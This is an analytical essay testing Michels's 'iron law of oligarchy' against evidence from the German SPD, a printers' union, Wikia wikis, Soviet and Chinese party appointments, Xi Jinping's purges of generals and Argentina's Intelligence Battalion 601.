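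Michels set out this "iron law of oligarchy" in *Political Parties* (1911), which is mainly about the German Social Democratic Party (SPD). Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the SPD as the world's first socialist party with a million members, and notes that Michels belonged to it from 1902 to 1907. The party campaigned for democracy in a state where the chancellor and the landed aristocracy held most of the power. It also claimed to be democratic itself, since members elected the officials and could in principle dismiss them at any time. Michels argued that in practice a few leaders controlled the SPD, just as a few leaders controlled the conservative parties it attacked.

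### How elected leaders become hard to remove

*Oligarchy*, a set of passages from Michels's book, starts with the problem of size. Ten thousand members can't meet regularly in one hall or all hear the same speaker, so they have to delegate. At first they control their delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes, and he could not negotiate over wages without a written authority signed by every member. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that any of them could learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Some early English unions filled posts by rotation or by lot.

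These controls become impractical as the work gets harder. Someone who negotiates with employers or drafts laws needs legal knowledge and skill at speaking, and a lottery can't guarantee either. So organizations look for experts and then start to train them. The SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 already had jobs in the labour movement, 49 got one straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. He noticed that students who didn't get a post tended to resent the party for having encouraged them.

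Trained officials soon know far more about the party's affairs than the members, who get only summary reports. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), lists three advantages that keep officials in control. They have information they can use to win support for their plans. They run the party's newspapers and can travel at its expense to argue their case. They also have more practice at making speeches, writing articles and organizing meetings.

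Most members don't try to stop their leaders. In Michels's view, members may complain now and then, but they are glad that someone else will do the work. He roughly estimated that between a thirtieth and a tenth of a party's voters joined a local branch. Fewer attended meetings regularly, and an executive committee of about half a dozen people had the most power. Members also felt grateful to long-serving leaders, especially those who had worked for the party when the government was persecuting it.

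Because leaders are hard to replace, they can get their way by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a disagreement with party members about a general strike. Voters re-elected 21 of them. If leaders always had that seven-in-eight chance of surviving a challenge, about half would still be in place after five challenges, compared with 3% if the chance were one in two. This is retention, one of the four routes to the top, and it keeps kind leaders in place as well as ruthless ones.

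Leaders also protect one another. In several parts of Germany, SPD leaders took turns nominating each other as delegates to the party congress, a milder version of what happens in party machines that appoint their own electors. Members rarely objected and often didn't notice. Newcomers had to wait, and a branch might still consider someone a "young" member after eight or ten years. When a Young Socialist movement appeared, the party and union leaders disliked it at first, but then took control of it through a committee on which the Young Socialists had four of the twelve seats.

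Michels thought that any leader could lose power. Ambitious newcomers sometimes forced their way in, and existing leaders might adopt popular opinions to keep them out. But he thought that when leaders fell, others replaced them and ordinary members remained as powerless as before.

### Concentrated control and changed goals

Michels's argument has two parts, which later researchers treat separately. The first is *concentration of control*, in which a small, stable group comes to make the decisions. The second is *goal transformation*, in which the organization's own survival or its leaders' interests replace its original aims. Either can happen without the other. A hospital that the same three doctors have run for thirty years may still put its patients first, while a charity that changes its director every two years may spend most of its effort raising money to survive.

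Michels attributed goal transformation to the way holding office changes a person's life. A factory worker who becomes a party official earns a middle-class living and raises his children in a middle-class home. If the government bans the party or a failed strike ruins it, he may have to go back to the factory, so he has good reason to avoid risks that the party's founders would have taken. Michels later applied this argument to the First World War, which most European socialist parties failed to oppose despite their principles. He thought they had come to depend on their nation states and were unwilling to endanger themselves. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that the leaders had an interest in the party's growth as well as its survival.

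This suggests another way to read Paul Christiano's example of companies obsessed with growth. An organization can act to preserve and expand itself, as some government agencies do when they outlive their purpose, even if nobody in it is especially ambitious. Its officials only need to want to keep their jobs.

Michels was explicit that his law didn't depend on power-hungry leaders. Leaving aside the leaders' tendency to band together and the members' gratitude and passivity, he thought the main cause of oligarchy was that a large party can't manage without leaders. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* likewise describes leaders who believe in democracy but end up acting against it because the organization needs things such as quick decisions and full-time staff. Drochon adds that Michels believed the leaders meant well.

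Personality plays some part in Michels's account. He put force of will first among the qualities that allow people to lead a crowd, followed by knowledge, strong convictions and self-confidence. He mentioned kindness only as an exception. He also complained that members preferred a good speaker to someone who said little and worked hard. This is selection for personal traits, but it sounds more like the advantage extraverts have in surveys and career studies than an advantage for ruthless people. Most of his argument concerns how leaders change after they take office, which is the second term in Price's equation.

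The evidence for goal transformation in the SPD is weaker than the evidence for concentrated control, because it depends on what the members wanted. Michels assumed that German workers wanted a revolution and that cautious officials had let them down. In a list of objections sent to Michels in December 1910, his mentor Max Weber questioned whether leaders and members had conflicting interests. Drochon cites later research suggesting that ordinary members cared more about better living conditions than about revolution. If so, the officials who gave up on revolution were doing what the members wanted.

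Michels may also have overestimated how docile party members were. He had been active in Marburg, a university town where most party members were craftsmen. Many were printers, who depended on academics for books to print and tended to defer to them. Weber thought factory workers in the big cities were more defiant.

### The printers' union that kept two parties

The best-known exception to the iron law also involves printers. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. For decades two organized parties had contested its elections, and each had repeatedly unseated the other. In most American unions at the time, the national officers rarely faced organized opposition.

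Lipset and his colleagues found several reasons for this, each of which weakens a step in Michels's argument. Printers earned good wages, so an officer who lost an election could return to his old trade without losing much income or status. In other workers' organizations, as Michels points out, leaders who are used to a middle-class position find it hard to go back to manual work, so they have more reason to cling to office.

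Printers also spent a lot of their free time together, partly because many worked at night. They had their own clubs and sports teams, which the union's leaders did not run. Members could hear criticism of the leaders there and learn to organize people, so the leaders had no monopoly on information or political skill. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014), summarize the explanation as a culture of participation across many levels of authority and experience in the union.

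The union's history also helped. Its local branches were older than the national organization and had kept much of their independence. An opposition party could run a big local branch while it was out of national office, which gave it experienced candidates and a base of supporters. After many elections, both sides had come to accept opposition to the leadership as normal and not a betrayal of the union.

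One could defend Michels by saying that the union simply had two oligarchies that took turns, since he did say that leaders give way only to other leaders. *Michels, Robert* objects that it matters whether elections can remove leaders or only death and violent revolt can. If two groups of leaders compete, each needs the votes of members who belong to neither, which gives those members some influence over policy. Michels half accepted this. Drochon notes that his book ends with two possible limits on oligarchy, better education and competition between rival oligarchies, and that later writers have often overlooked this passage.

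The printers' union refutes the claim that every large organization must become an oligarchy, but it doesn't show how often organizations escape, because Lipset and his colleagues chose to study it for being so unusual. They concluded that unions and other associations vary more than an iron law would allow. Still, they were almost as pessimistic as Michels about other organizations, since few have independent branches and well-paid members with an active social life of their own.

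Michels had chosen his case for the opposite reason. A party that rejected oligarchy on principle seemed an unlikely place to find it, so finding it there would suggest that it was general. But *Michels, Robert* points out that workers' organizations also had features that favoured oligarchy, such as members with little education or access to information. Comparing the SPD with the printers' union shows that both outcomes are possible, but not which is more common.

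### Union branches that changed course

An organization might also become oligarchic and then recover. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman (2000) looked for such cases in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy*, a study of local union branches in northern California. By the 1980s many American unions mainly handled grievances and negotiated contracts for their existing members, and did little to recruit new workers even as their membership shrank. Some branches then began putting a lot of money and effort into recruitment and using confrontational tactics such as street protests.

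Voss and Sherman interviewed organizers and compared the branches that had changed a great deal with those that had changed little. Three things set the changed branches apart: a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some of those leaders had been activists outside the labour movement and saw the unions' decline as a reason to do things differently, and the national union had pushed for the change.

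These branches had reversed goal transformation, since they went back to building a movement after years of looking after an institution. But they didn't necessarily become more democratic. Part of the pressure to change came from national headquarters, which in some cases had replaced the local leaders. Michels thought that concentrated power makes an organization conservative, but here powerful people at the top forced timid branches to take more risks. Weber had anticipated this in his letter, where he pointed out that the Jacobins, who ruled France during the most radical phase of its revolution, had used power to revolutionary effect.

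Voss and Sherman's study covers only a small number of branches in one region, and they knew which branches had changed when they looked for the reasons. Other branches may have had a crisis, new leaders and pressure from above without changing. Organizers may also give themselves too much credit when they explain a success. The study does show that goal transformation can be reversed, and that outsiders can help. This fits Christiano's exception for successful suppression, although the national unions were suppressing timidity rather than ambition.

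### What counts as an oligarchy

Researchers need to agree on what an oligarchy is before they can settle whether the iron law is true. *Michels, Robert* lists ten things that Michels called oligarchic. They include the emergence of leaders, a paid staff, centralized authority, new goals, rigid opinions, fewer chances for members to take part, and leaders who win over their opponents by giving them posts. A label that covers so many things becomes "quite meaningless", according to the entry.

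The printers' union had professional leaders and a paid staff, so it was an oligarchy in some of Michels's senses, yet its members regularly removed their leaders from office. Researchers who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the union is evidence for or against the iron law.

Michels also set a very high standard for democracy. According to Drochon, he thought that members must in some sense rule directly, and he saw little value in representation. Lipset objected that this standard makes the law true by definition. If any separation between leaders and followers counts as oligarchy, then every organization with leaders is an oligarchy, and no observation could count against the law.

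Darcy Leach (2005) tried to solve this with a narrower definition in *The Iron Law of What Again?* She defines an oligarchy as a minority with entrenched and illegitimate authority or influence, which generally gets what it wants even when the majority wants something else. A treasurer whom members have re-elected for twenty years because she does the job well is not an oligarch in this sense, but she would become one if the members wanted to replace her and couldn't. The definition also covers informal groups with no official leaders, where a few friends may decide everything before the meeting starts.

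Leach's definition makes the law possible to refute but harder to test. Counting paid officials is easy, but a researcher who uses her definition also has to find out what the majority wants, whether members regard the leaders' authority as legitimate, and who wins when leaders and members disagree. If members have stopped expressing opinions because nobody listens, the records may show no disagreement.

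### Growth and authority in 683 wikis

Case studies can't show what usually happens as organizations grow. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tried to find out by studying hundreds of *wikis*, which are websites that readers can edit, like Wikipedia. They chose wikis hosted by Wikia, a company founded in 2004, on subjects such as video games and television series. Anyone could open an account and contribute, and contributors were unpaid.

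Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 of Wikia's wikis by number of contributors and kept the top 1%. After they removed wikis with corrupted records, 683 remained, with a median of 218 contributors. The data included every edit from 2004 to April 2010, divided into 146,858 observations, each covering one wiki for one week. Shaw and Hill did not choose wikis for how democratic they looked, so the sample avoids the main weakness of the case studies.

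Some members of each wiki are *administrators*, who can delete pages, lock them against editing and block other users. They have power in the sense used here because they can punish people. The median wiki had seven administrators. The software sets no limit on their number, and adding one costs nothing, so a wiki doesn't have to ration these positions as a company does.

Shaw and Hill tested three predictions about what happens as more people contribute to a wiki:

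1. The wiki becomes less likely to add a new administrator in any given week.
2. Administrators do more of the editing on "project" pages, where members discuss and write the wiki's rules.
3. Administrators more often undo the work of experienced contributors.

The first two predictions concern concentration of control. The third is meant to capture goal transformation, because an administrator who undoes a regular member's work presumably disagrees with that member about what the wiki should contain. To leave out vandalism and spam, Shaw and Hill counted only contributors who had made at least five edits that nobody had undone and who had had no more than a quarter of their edits undone.

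All three results pointed in the direction Michels would have predicted. The analysis adjusted for the wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and how many people and edits it had that week. For the second and third predictions, it also adjusted for the total number of project-page edits or of edits by experienced contributors. The models for these two predictions have the form

$$\ln Y = \beta \ln A + \text{(adjustments)} + u + \varepsilon$$

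$Y$ is the weekly number of edits or reversals by administrators, and $A$ is the number of registered accounts that have ever contributed. The term $u$ allows for lasting differences between wikis, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Because the model relates logarithms, doubling $A$ multiplies $Y$ by $2^\beta$. The first model instead has the log odds of adding an administrator on the left side, so doubling $A$ multiplies those odds by $2^\beta$.

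| What happens in a week | Coefficient, $\beta$ | Change if accounts double |
|---|---|---|
| The wiki adds an administrator | −0.210 | Odds fall by 14% |
| Administrators edit project pages | 0.025 | 1.7% more edits |
| Administrators undo experienced contributors' work | 0.045 | 3.2% more reversals |
| Other members edit project pages | −0.002 | No clear change |

In Shaw and Hill's first result, one log unit more contributors, or about 2.7 times as many, multiplies a wiki's odds of adding an administrator in a given week by 0.81. Wikis added one in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. With 2.7 times as many contributors and everything else the same, a wiki would add one about every 14 months.

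The other two effects are much smaller than Shaw and Hill report. In the manuscript that the *Journal of Communication* accepted, they write that 1% more accounts goes with 3% more project-page edits by administrators and 5% more reversals. They repeat these figures in a short summary for a conference later in 2014. But a coefficient of 0.025 means that 1% more accounts goes with about 0.025% more edits, so the 3% figure is about a hundred times too large. The number of accounts would have to triple for reversals to rise by 5%.

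Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the effects are small in absolute terms. They amount to a fraction of an edit per week for a typical wiki and stay almost flat over much of the range of wiki sizes. Shaw and Hill point out that even one reversal can discourage a volunteer, but also that members might not notice an extra one every few weeks. Results of this size show that the wikis drifted in the direction Michels predicted, but not that they became oligarchies.

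### What growth means in the wiki study

The first result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the analysis held constant the number of active contributors and edits each week. The number of accounts includes everyone who has ever contributed, so it can never fall. If two wikis have the same number of active contributors and edits this week, but one has twice as many accounts, the extra accounts belong to people who are not active now, many of whom have probably left. The wiki with more accounts may add fewer administrators because it is past its peak and has less need of them.

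As a wiki gains accounts, its pages, active contributors and weekly edits usually grow too. Shaw and Hill also report coefficients for pages (−0.763), active contributors (0.116) and edits (0.996). Adding these to the −0.210 for accounts gives 0.139. Under this model, a wiki twice as large in all four respects, with the same age and number of administrators, has about 10% higher odds of adding an administrator. Administrators would still become scarcer relative to members, since the membership has doubled. Michels would expect that, but it would also be expected if seven administrators can look after 400 contributors nearly as easily as 200.

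Existing administrators also don't seem to shut newcomers out as their own numbers grow. In Shaw and Hill's results, wikis with many administrators were more likely to add another (the coefficient is positive, 0.666), although they write that such wikis were less likely to. This may only reflect lasting differences between wikis, since some communities grant administrator status freely and others hardly ever do.

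The evidence that administrators became more dominant on project pages is more consistent, though the effect is small. Administrators edited these pages slightly more as accounts increased, and other members did not. Shaw and Hill also counted everyone who edited project pages, administrator or not, and found that for the same amount of activity, slightly fewer people took part as accounts increased. That result guards against the possibility that influential members without the title had taken over. All the main results were similar in analyses of only the largest 300 or 100 wikis.

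Undoing edits is a weak measure of goal transformation. An administrator might undo an experienced contributor's work because it repeats something on another page, and the contributor might agree. As more people edit the same pages, administrators and ordinary members alike are also likely to undo each other's work more often. Shaw and Hill checked whether ordinary members had become more active on project pages, but not whether they had undone experienced contributors' edits more often, so the rise in reversals by administrators could be part of a general rise in disagreement.

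One wiki that they describe in detail, about the city of Seattle, seems to fit only one of the two parts of Michels's law, with concentrated control but no growing conflict between leaders and members. It added no administrators after late 2005, although the number of accounts and edits kept increasing until 2010. Over time, its administrators undid experienced contributors' work less often.

### Entrenchment and the wish for power

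Even if the wikis did become more oligarchic, the study doesn't show that anyone was seeking power. Shaw and Hill conclude that a small group "present at the beginning" monopolized the formal positions, but their three tests compare numbers of people and edits. They had no information about the administrators' personalities or motives, so they couldn't test whether early administrators were more ambitious than the people who joined later.

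An administrator who rejects every candidate for the role because she wants to stay in charge is seeking power, but the records would look the same if nobody had asked for the role or if the administrators had never thought of offering it. Editing the rules is part of an administrator's job. An administrator who does more of it might be tightening her control, or she might be the only one willing to do dull work, which was Michels's explanation for why members let their leaders take over.

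Early members of a wiki also have an advantage unrelated to their character. When there are only four contributors, somebody has to have administrator rights, and the first people to arrive are the obvious choice. If they keep those rights for years, the leadership in year five mainly reflects who joined in the first year. This process preserves a founding group whether it is ruthless or kind. It would increase the share of ruthless leaders only if ruthless people were more likely to start organizations or less likely to leave them, and none of the studies of the iron law measures either tendency.

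Entrenchment makes mistakes in choosing leaders more harmful. If a promotion process occasionally picks a bully, an organization that replaces its leaders every two years can tolerate the mistake more easily than one whose leaders stay for twenty. Regular defeats for incumbents and a tolerable life after office, which protected members most in the printers' example, would help against ruthless leaders as well as well-meaning ones who had stayed too long.

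Wikis differ from political parties in ways that could make oligarchy more or less likely. Unhappy contributors can leave freely, and Shaw and Hill cite research suggesting that organizations that are easy to leave tend to be less democratic, presumably because critics go elsewhere instead of organizing an opposition. But wiki administrators are unpaid, so one of Michels's main reasons for goal transformation, officials' fear of losing their salaries, doesn't apply to them.

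### Wikipedia and organizations that vote by software

The sociologist Piotr Konieczny reached a more optimistic conclusion about Wikipedia itself in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009). After an ethnographic study, based on close observation of how people in the community behaved, he judged that wikis are good at resisting domination by a small minority. The software helps because anyone can propose a rule change, discuss it in public and see who has changed what. A wiki's leaders can't hide information from members the way Michels's party officials could by controlling the newspapers and the accounts.

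Konieczny's findings and Shaw and Hill's don't necessarily conflict. Wikipedia was not one of the 683 wikis Shaw and Hill studied. It is far larger than any of them and has enough committed volunteers to produce rival groups. Konieczny asked whether a minority dominated one community, while Shaw and Hill asked whether several indicators changed with community size across many wikis. A wiki could move slightly towards oligarchy as it grows and still be much more open than a political party. Shaw and Hill say that some wikis in their sample seemed robustly democratic, although they regard these as exceptions.

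Other observers of Wikipedia are less confident. *The Iron Law of Oligarchy*, a blog post by a researcher who wrote a dissertation on the site, finds Michels's closing pages relevant to its long-serving administrators. There Michels compared democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal. He expected an endless cycle in which new critics attack the old leaders, replace them and eventually become like them.

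Voting power can be concentrated in a few hands even in organizations that seem to avoid Michels's original problem by letting members vote directly. In organizations that run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single member controls, members hold digital tokens that allow them to vote on proposals. Software can count the votes and carry out some decisions automatically. Ten thousand people can vote from home without a hall, a speaker or a delegate. In 2022 the analytics company Chainalysis examined ten major organizations of this kind and found that in several of them fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power.

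This apparent extreme oligarchy isn't good evidence for Michels's law, because votes in these organizations usually depend on how many tokens someone owns, and founders and early investors often start with a large share. Power may therefore be concentrated from the first day, as it can be in a company with a few big shareholders. Michels claimed that leaders take control even in organizations where every member has one vote. A better test would be to follow blockchain-run organizations as they grow, and record whether small holders stop voting and how often large holders outvote them when the two groups disagree.

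## Records of factions in ruling parties and security services

Members of the German party that Michels studied could in principle vote their leaders out. The Soviet Communist Party also held elections, but in the 1920s its central office came to appoint many of the people who ran the elections. Authoritarian parties and armies keep career records, so researchers can often check who rose, whom they had worked with and who later fell.

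### The circular flow of power

On paper, authority in the Soviet party came from below. Local branches sent delegates to a party congress, which elected the Central Committee. The committee then elected the Politburo, which made the main decisions, and the Secretariat, which ran the party's administration. But the Secretariat also assigned the secretaries who ran the local branches. The historian Robert Daniels called the result a "circular flow of power":

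1. The Secretariat appoints local secretaries.
2. The local secretaries influence which delegates their branches send to the congress.
3. The delegates elect the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee confirms the head of the Secretariat, who goes on appointing local secretaries.

A faction that controls the Secretariat can therefore choose the people who select it. It can gain support without rigging votes, even if its appointees are only weakly loyal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the head of the Secretariat fills 30% of the local posts each year, and four in five of his appointees send delegates who support him, compared with two in five of the other secretaries. His support at the congress rises from 40% to 52% in the first year, 60% in the second and 66% in the third.

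In an ordinary promotion, candidates have to satisfy a boss they didn't choose, but here the winners of one round appoint the people who will judge the next. Loyalty to a patron can therefore build up over time, whereas a trait such as ruthlessness builds up only if bosses pick successors who resemble them. But loyalty would grow just as well around a mild patron as around a cruel one.

Joseph Stalin became General Secretary in April 1922. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* describes how Stalin used the post to set the Politburo's agenda and put his own people in key jobs, which gave him working majorities in the Politburo and the Central Committee. Politburo members could argue freely until a majority formed, but after that they all had to support the decision, so a bare majority was enough to control policy. His opponents also had trouble organizing because the party had banned factions in 1921.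 Such a ban mainly hurts groups that need to meet and campaign, since a faction that controls appointments can grow through routine staffing decisions.

Siegelbaum writes in *Lenin's Succession* that Stalin seemed to lack the brilliance and speaking skill that people associated with the party's leader, and that the Secretariat was not a very exalted body at the time. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes Nikita Khrushchev, a later Soviet leader, telling a party congress in 1956 that 99% of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. People in surveys and laboratory groups tend to pick outgoing leaders, but Stalin's case suggests that someone who controls appointments can rise without being outgoing.

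Historians disagree about how much of this Stalin planned. *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (Harris, 2017) criticizes the common view that the Bolsheviks were authoritarian by nature or that Stalin hijacked the revolution to satisfy his lust for power. The chronology partly supports this criticism. *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923* (Daniels, 1957) places the crucial changes in the years just after the civil war, starting before Stalin became General Secretary. According to *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the party created the post to make administration more efficient and to supervise its staff. A party that governs a huge country has thousands of jobs to fill, and whoever makes the appointments gains power whether or not they wanted it.

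Still, a person who wants power will probably use such a post more fully than one who doesn't. The Soviet case can't show how often such people get the post, since it's a single case and historians study it because of how it ended.

The loop also gives a leader less security than the diagram suggests, because appointees can change sides. In 1957 most of the party's top leaders tried to remove Khrushchev, but the Central Committee, which included many regional secretaries he had promoted, kept him in office. In 1964 it accepted his removal. The loop does not protect the appointees either. Stalin no longer depended on the votes of the Central Committee elected in 1934 when, according to Khrushchev's speech to the 1956 congress, 98 of its 139 members and candidate members were arrested and shot.

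### Growth and connections in Chinese promotions

The Chinese Communist Party has a similar hierarchy. SCCEI's *Experience vs. Connections* describes a Central Committee of just under 400 people, including alternates, with a Politburo of about 25 and a seven-member Standing Committee above it. Because the party publishes many details of its officials' careers, researchers can compare those who advanced with those who didn't. They have argued for twenty years over whether the party promotes officials for economic results or for their connections.

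Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the top leaders of China's provinces between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. On this reading, the party runs something like the contest that Lazear and Rosen described, with provincial growth as the measure of output.

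Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, challenged this with a database of Central Committee members. They also used the order in which the party lists alternate members, which other researchers had overlooked. The order follows the number of votes each member received, so it measures standing more finely than job titles do. They counted an official as tied to a top leader if the two had come from the same place, attended the same school or worked in the same institution. According to Kostka and Yu's (2015) summary, ties to top leaders helped officials advance, as did education and collecting more revenue in their provinces, but economic growth did not.

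Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, followed provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009 and found that connections and performance reinforce each other. An earlier version, Kudamatsu, Jia and Seim's *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, explains that they measured performance by provincial growth and connections by whether a leader had once worked in the same branch of government as a current top politician. In their VoxEU summary, they write that neither connections nor an excellent record alone is enough to reach the top.

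*Factions in Nondemocracies* (Francois, Trebbi and Xiao, 2023) examined whole factions instead of ties between pairs of officials, using the biographies of Central Committee members and provincial officials from the end of the Deng Xiaoping era to Xi Jinping's presidency. Members of factions had a substantial advantage in promotion, but the top posts did not all go to one faction. At several levels of the hierarchy, officials from one faction tended to balance those from another.

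| Study | Officials | Measure of ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provincial leaders, 1979–1995 | None to particular leaders | Growth helps |
| Shih and colleagues | Central Committee members since the economic reforms | Shared birthplace, school or workplace | Ties help, growth does not |
| Jia and colleagues | Provincial leaders, 1993–2009 | Past work in the same branch of government | Growth helps more with ties |
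| Francois and colleagues | National and provincial officials, from the end of the Deng era to Xi | Membership of a faction | Factions help, and balance one another |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement could arise even if every study were right about its own data. Write $G$ for a leader's growth record and $T$ for a connection, which is 1 if he has one and 0 if he doesn't. A simple version of the model with both factors is

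$$\text{chance of promotion} = a + bG + cT + d\,(G \times T)$$

Here $b$ is the effect of growth for a leader without a connection, and $b + d$ is the effect for a leader with one. Jia and colleagues found that $d$ is positive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a one-standard-deviation improvement in growth adds ten percentage points to a connected leader's chance of promotion and nothing to anyone else's. If connected and unconnected leaders have similar growth records, a study that ignores connections will show an effect of four points if 40% of leaders are connected, but only one point if 10% are, which would be easy to miss.

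The studies also measure different kinds of success. A governor who becomes his province's party secretary counts as promoted in a study of provincial leaders, but his rank in the Central Committee may hardly change. Their findings on merit differ less than the argument over growth suggests, since raising revenue is also a kind of competence. In an earlier abstract of their paper, Shih, Adolph and Liu described a regime that cared about both merit and patronage.

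Growth may also matter more in junior posts. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) argues that rulers can reward economic results at lower levels, where a disloyal official can do little harm, and rely more on loyalty near the top. But the evidence from cities is mixed. *Incentive or Selection?*, which covers the leaders of 335 cities between 1999 and 2009, found that faster growth than elsewhere clearly raised their chances of promotion. Kostka and Yu, however, cite a 2008 study by Landry in which city leaders were neither rewarded for good economic performance nor penalized for poor performance. *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?* points out that earlier studies of mayors left out connections, which might hide the kind of effect Jia and colleagues found.

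It is also unclear what a "connection" measures. Two officials who worked in the same ministry may never have met, or may have disliked each other. If many of the recorded ties are not real relationships, the studies probably understate how much real ones matter. A patron may also promote a former colleague because he has seen him do good work, not out of favouritism. Jia and colleagues prefer another explanation, that connections make junior officials loyal, so top leaders can promote competent people without fearing that they will take over. This would weaken the trade-off between loyalty and competence in the viziers model. They found that connections and performance reinforce each other more strongly when the provincial leader is much younger than his patron. That fits their explanation, but it could also be because a boss tends to see more of a young subordinate's work than of an equal's.

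None of these studies shows that ruthless officials rise. Joining a faction is closer to the political behaviour that Anderson and colleagues found among powerful graduates, which can be honest or manipulative, than to ruthlessness. Members of the same faction can also compete for promotion. According to Chicago Booth's account of an early version of Francois and colleagues' model, when one member of the Shanghai faction is promoted, a fellow member at a similar rank becomes more likely to be passed over. An official whose counterpart belongs to a rival faction can expect more help from his own side. Each official therefore has some reason to want his allies to fail, which may limit how far any faction can spread.

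### The removal of China's top generals

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese party since 2012 and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission had seven members after the 2022 party congress. Five have since lost their positions, according to Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, was the first, in 2023. He Weidong and Miao Hua followed in 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that Xi had one active colleague left after the two lost their seats on the state commission in August. In September the government announced their removal for disloyalty and corruption, which Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top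 generals for ‘disloyalty’*, calls the latest in a long series of expulsions.

The removals extended well beyond the commission. Business Standard's *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026) carries a New York Times analysis of at least 30 generals and admirals who ran major departments and regional commands at the start of 2023. Only seven still appeared to be active three years later. The analysis relied on official announcements and state media, so some of the missing may have retired or stayed out of sight. Several officers whom Xi appointed as replacements have also disappeared from public view.

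If the official charges are true, Xi was breaking up a network. The notice of Zhang's expulsion said he had "formed cliques and factions", and the authorities also accused him of taking bribes to help others win promotion. An officer who sells promotions gains subordinates who owe him their careers, much as the Soviet Secretariat did by appointing local secretaries.

But outsiders can't tell whether that was why he fell. The party investigates its own generals and publishes only its conclusions, and it uses the phrase "serious violations of discipline and law" for many kinds of case. If bribery was common among senior officers, the charge could be accurate without explaining why Xi moved against Zhang rather than someone else, or why he did it in 2026. Antena 3's *Val de epurări fără precedent în armata chineză* suggests that Xi may have been dissatisfied with the army's obedience and the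 pace of its modernization. It also mentions claims, which it describes as unconfirmed, that he wanted to stop groups from forming around senior officers. In a related case, Zee News' *Xi purges Chinas top generals* reports that Zhao Zongqi, a retired regional commander, lost his seat on China's top political advisory body without any public reason or announced investigation.

Observers had long considered Zhang one of Xi's closest military allies, according to Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, and the two men's fathers had served together in the Chinese civil war. Xi had also chosen most of the high command himself, but evidently that didn't convince him he could rely on them.

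This makes the case hard to classify under Christiano's claim, which allows that suppression can stop influence-seekers from taking over. One could equally describe the removals as successful suppression of a powerful faction or as an influence-seeker at the top removing the last people able to check him, and both descriptions may be true. Zhang Shengmin, the remaining general on the commission, had overseen the military purges and investigated the officers who were removed.

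### Who joined Argentina's secret police

The Chinese records contain little about why officers wanted their jobs. A study of Argentina's last dictatorship addresses this question more directly. Intelligence Battalion 601 ran the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of thousands of Argentines between 1975 and 1983. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) ask whether people who do such work are sadistic psychopaths, fanatics or people forced by the regime to take part, and they answer that many were officers with poor career prospects.

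For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of 4,287 army officers who had graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in the battalion. The researchers scored each officer's place in his graduating class as

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{class size} - 1}$$

so that the best cadet scores 0 and the worst 100. They then estimated how an officer's chance of joining the battalion varied with $R$, adjusting for his age on entering the academy, his branch of the army, the literacy rate in his home province, and the length and period of his training.

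An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of joining the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class (95% interval 2% to 4%) and a 9% chance if he had graduated at the bottom (5% to 14%). Scharpf and Gläßel call this a 360% increase, but 9% is 3.6 times 2.5%, an increase of 260%. The difference is large, though "dominate" in their title is a little strong, because the simplest version of their model implies that about a third of the battalion's officers came from the top half of their class.

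Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to the army's "up-or-out" promotion system, which forced officers to retire if they were repeatedly passed over. Cadets with poor results rarely got into the advanced courses that led to senior posts, and without those courses they also had less to offer a civilian employer. Secret police work was stressful and carried a stigma, so successful officers had little reason to want it, but it gave officers facing early retirement a chance to show commitment with less competition.

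Officers who served in the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer, on average, than others from the same years with similar class ranks, and retired at higher ranks. Within the battalion, academy results no longer clearly predicted who won promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel think that superiors who had been weak students themselves preferred subordinates who wouldn't overtake them, but the sample of 152 could also have been too small to detect a real effect of academy results.

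The records list who served in the battalion but not who asked to. Officers could state a preference each year, but the general staff decided. The dictatorship may have preferred weak officers, as the theories about loyalty and competence predict, or weak officers may have been the main applicants. Scharpf and Gläßel think both happened. They found that new members with poor academy results were more likely to start in the department that carried out kidnappings. Commanders decided these placements, which suggests they deliberately used officers who had few alternatives.

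Some officers may also have done poorly at the academy because they were impulsive or aggressive. Scharpf and Gläßel had no personality tests, so they can't rule this out. But academic work and military leadership made up about 80% of a cadet's grade, and athletics and his disciplinary record made up the rest. It would be surprising if that smaller part explained the whole pattern.

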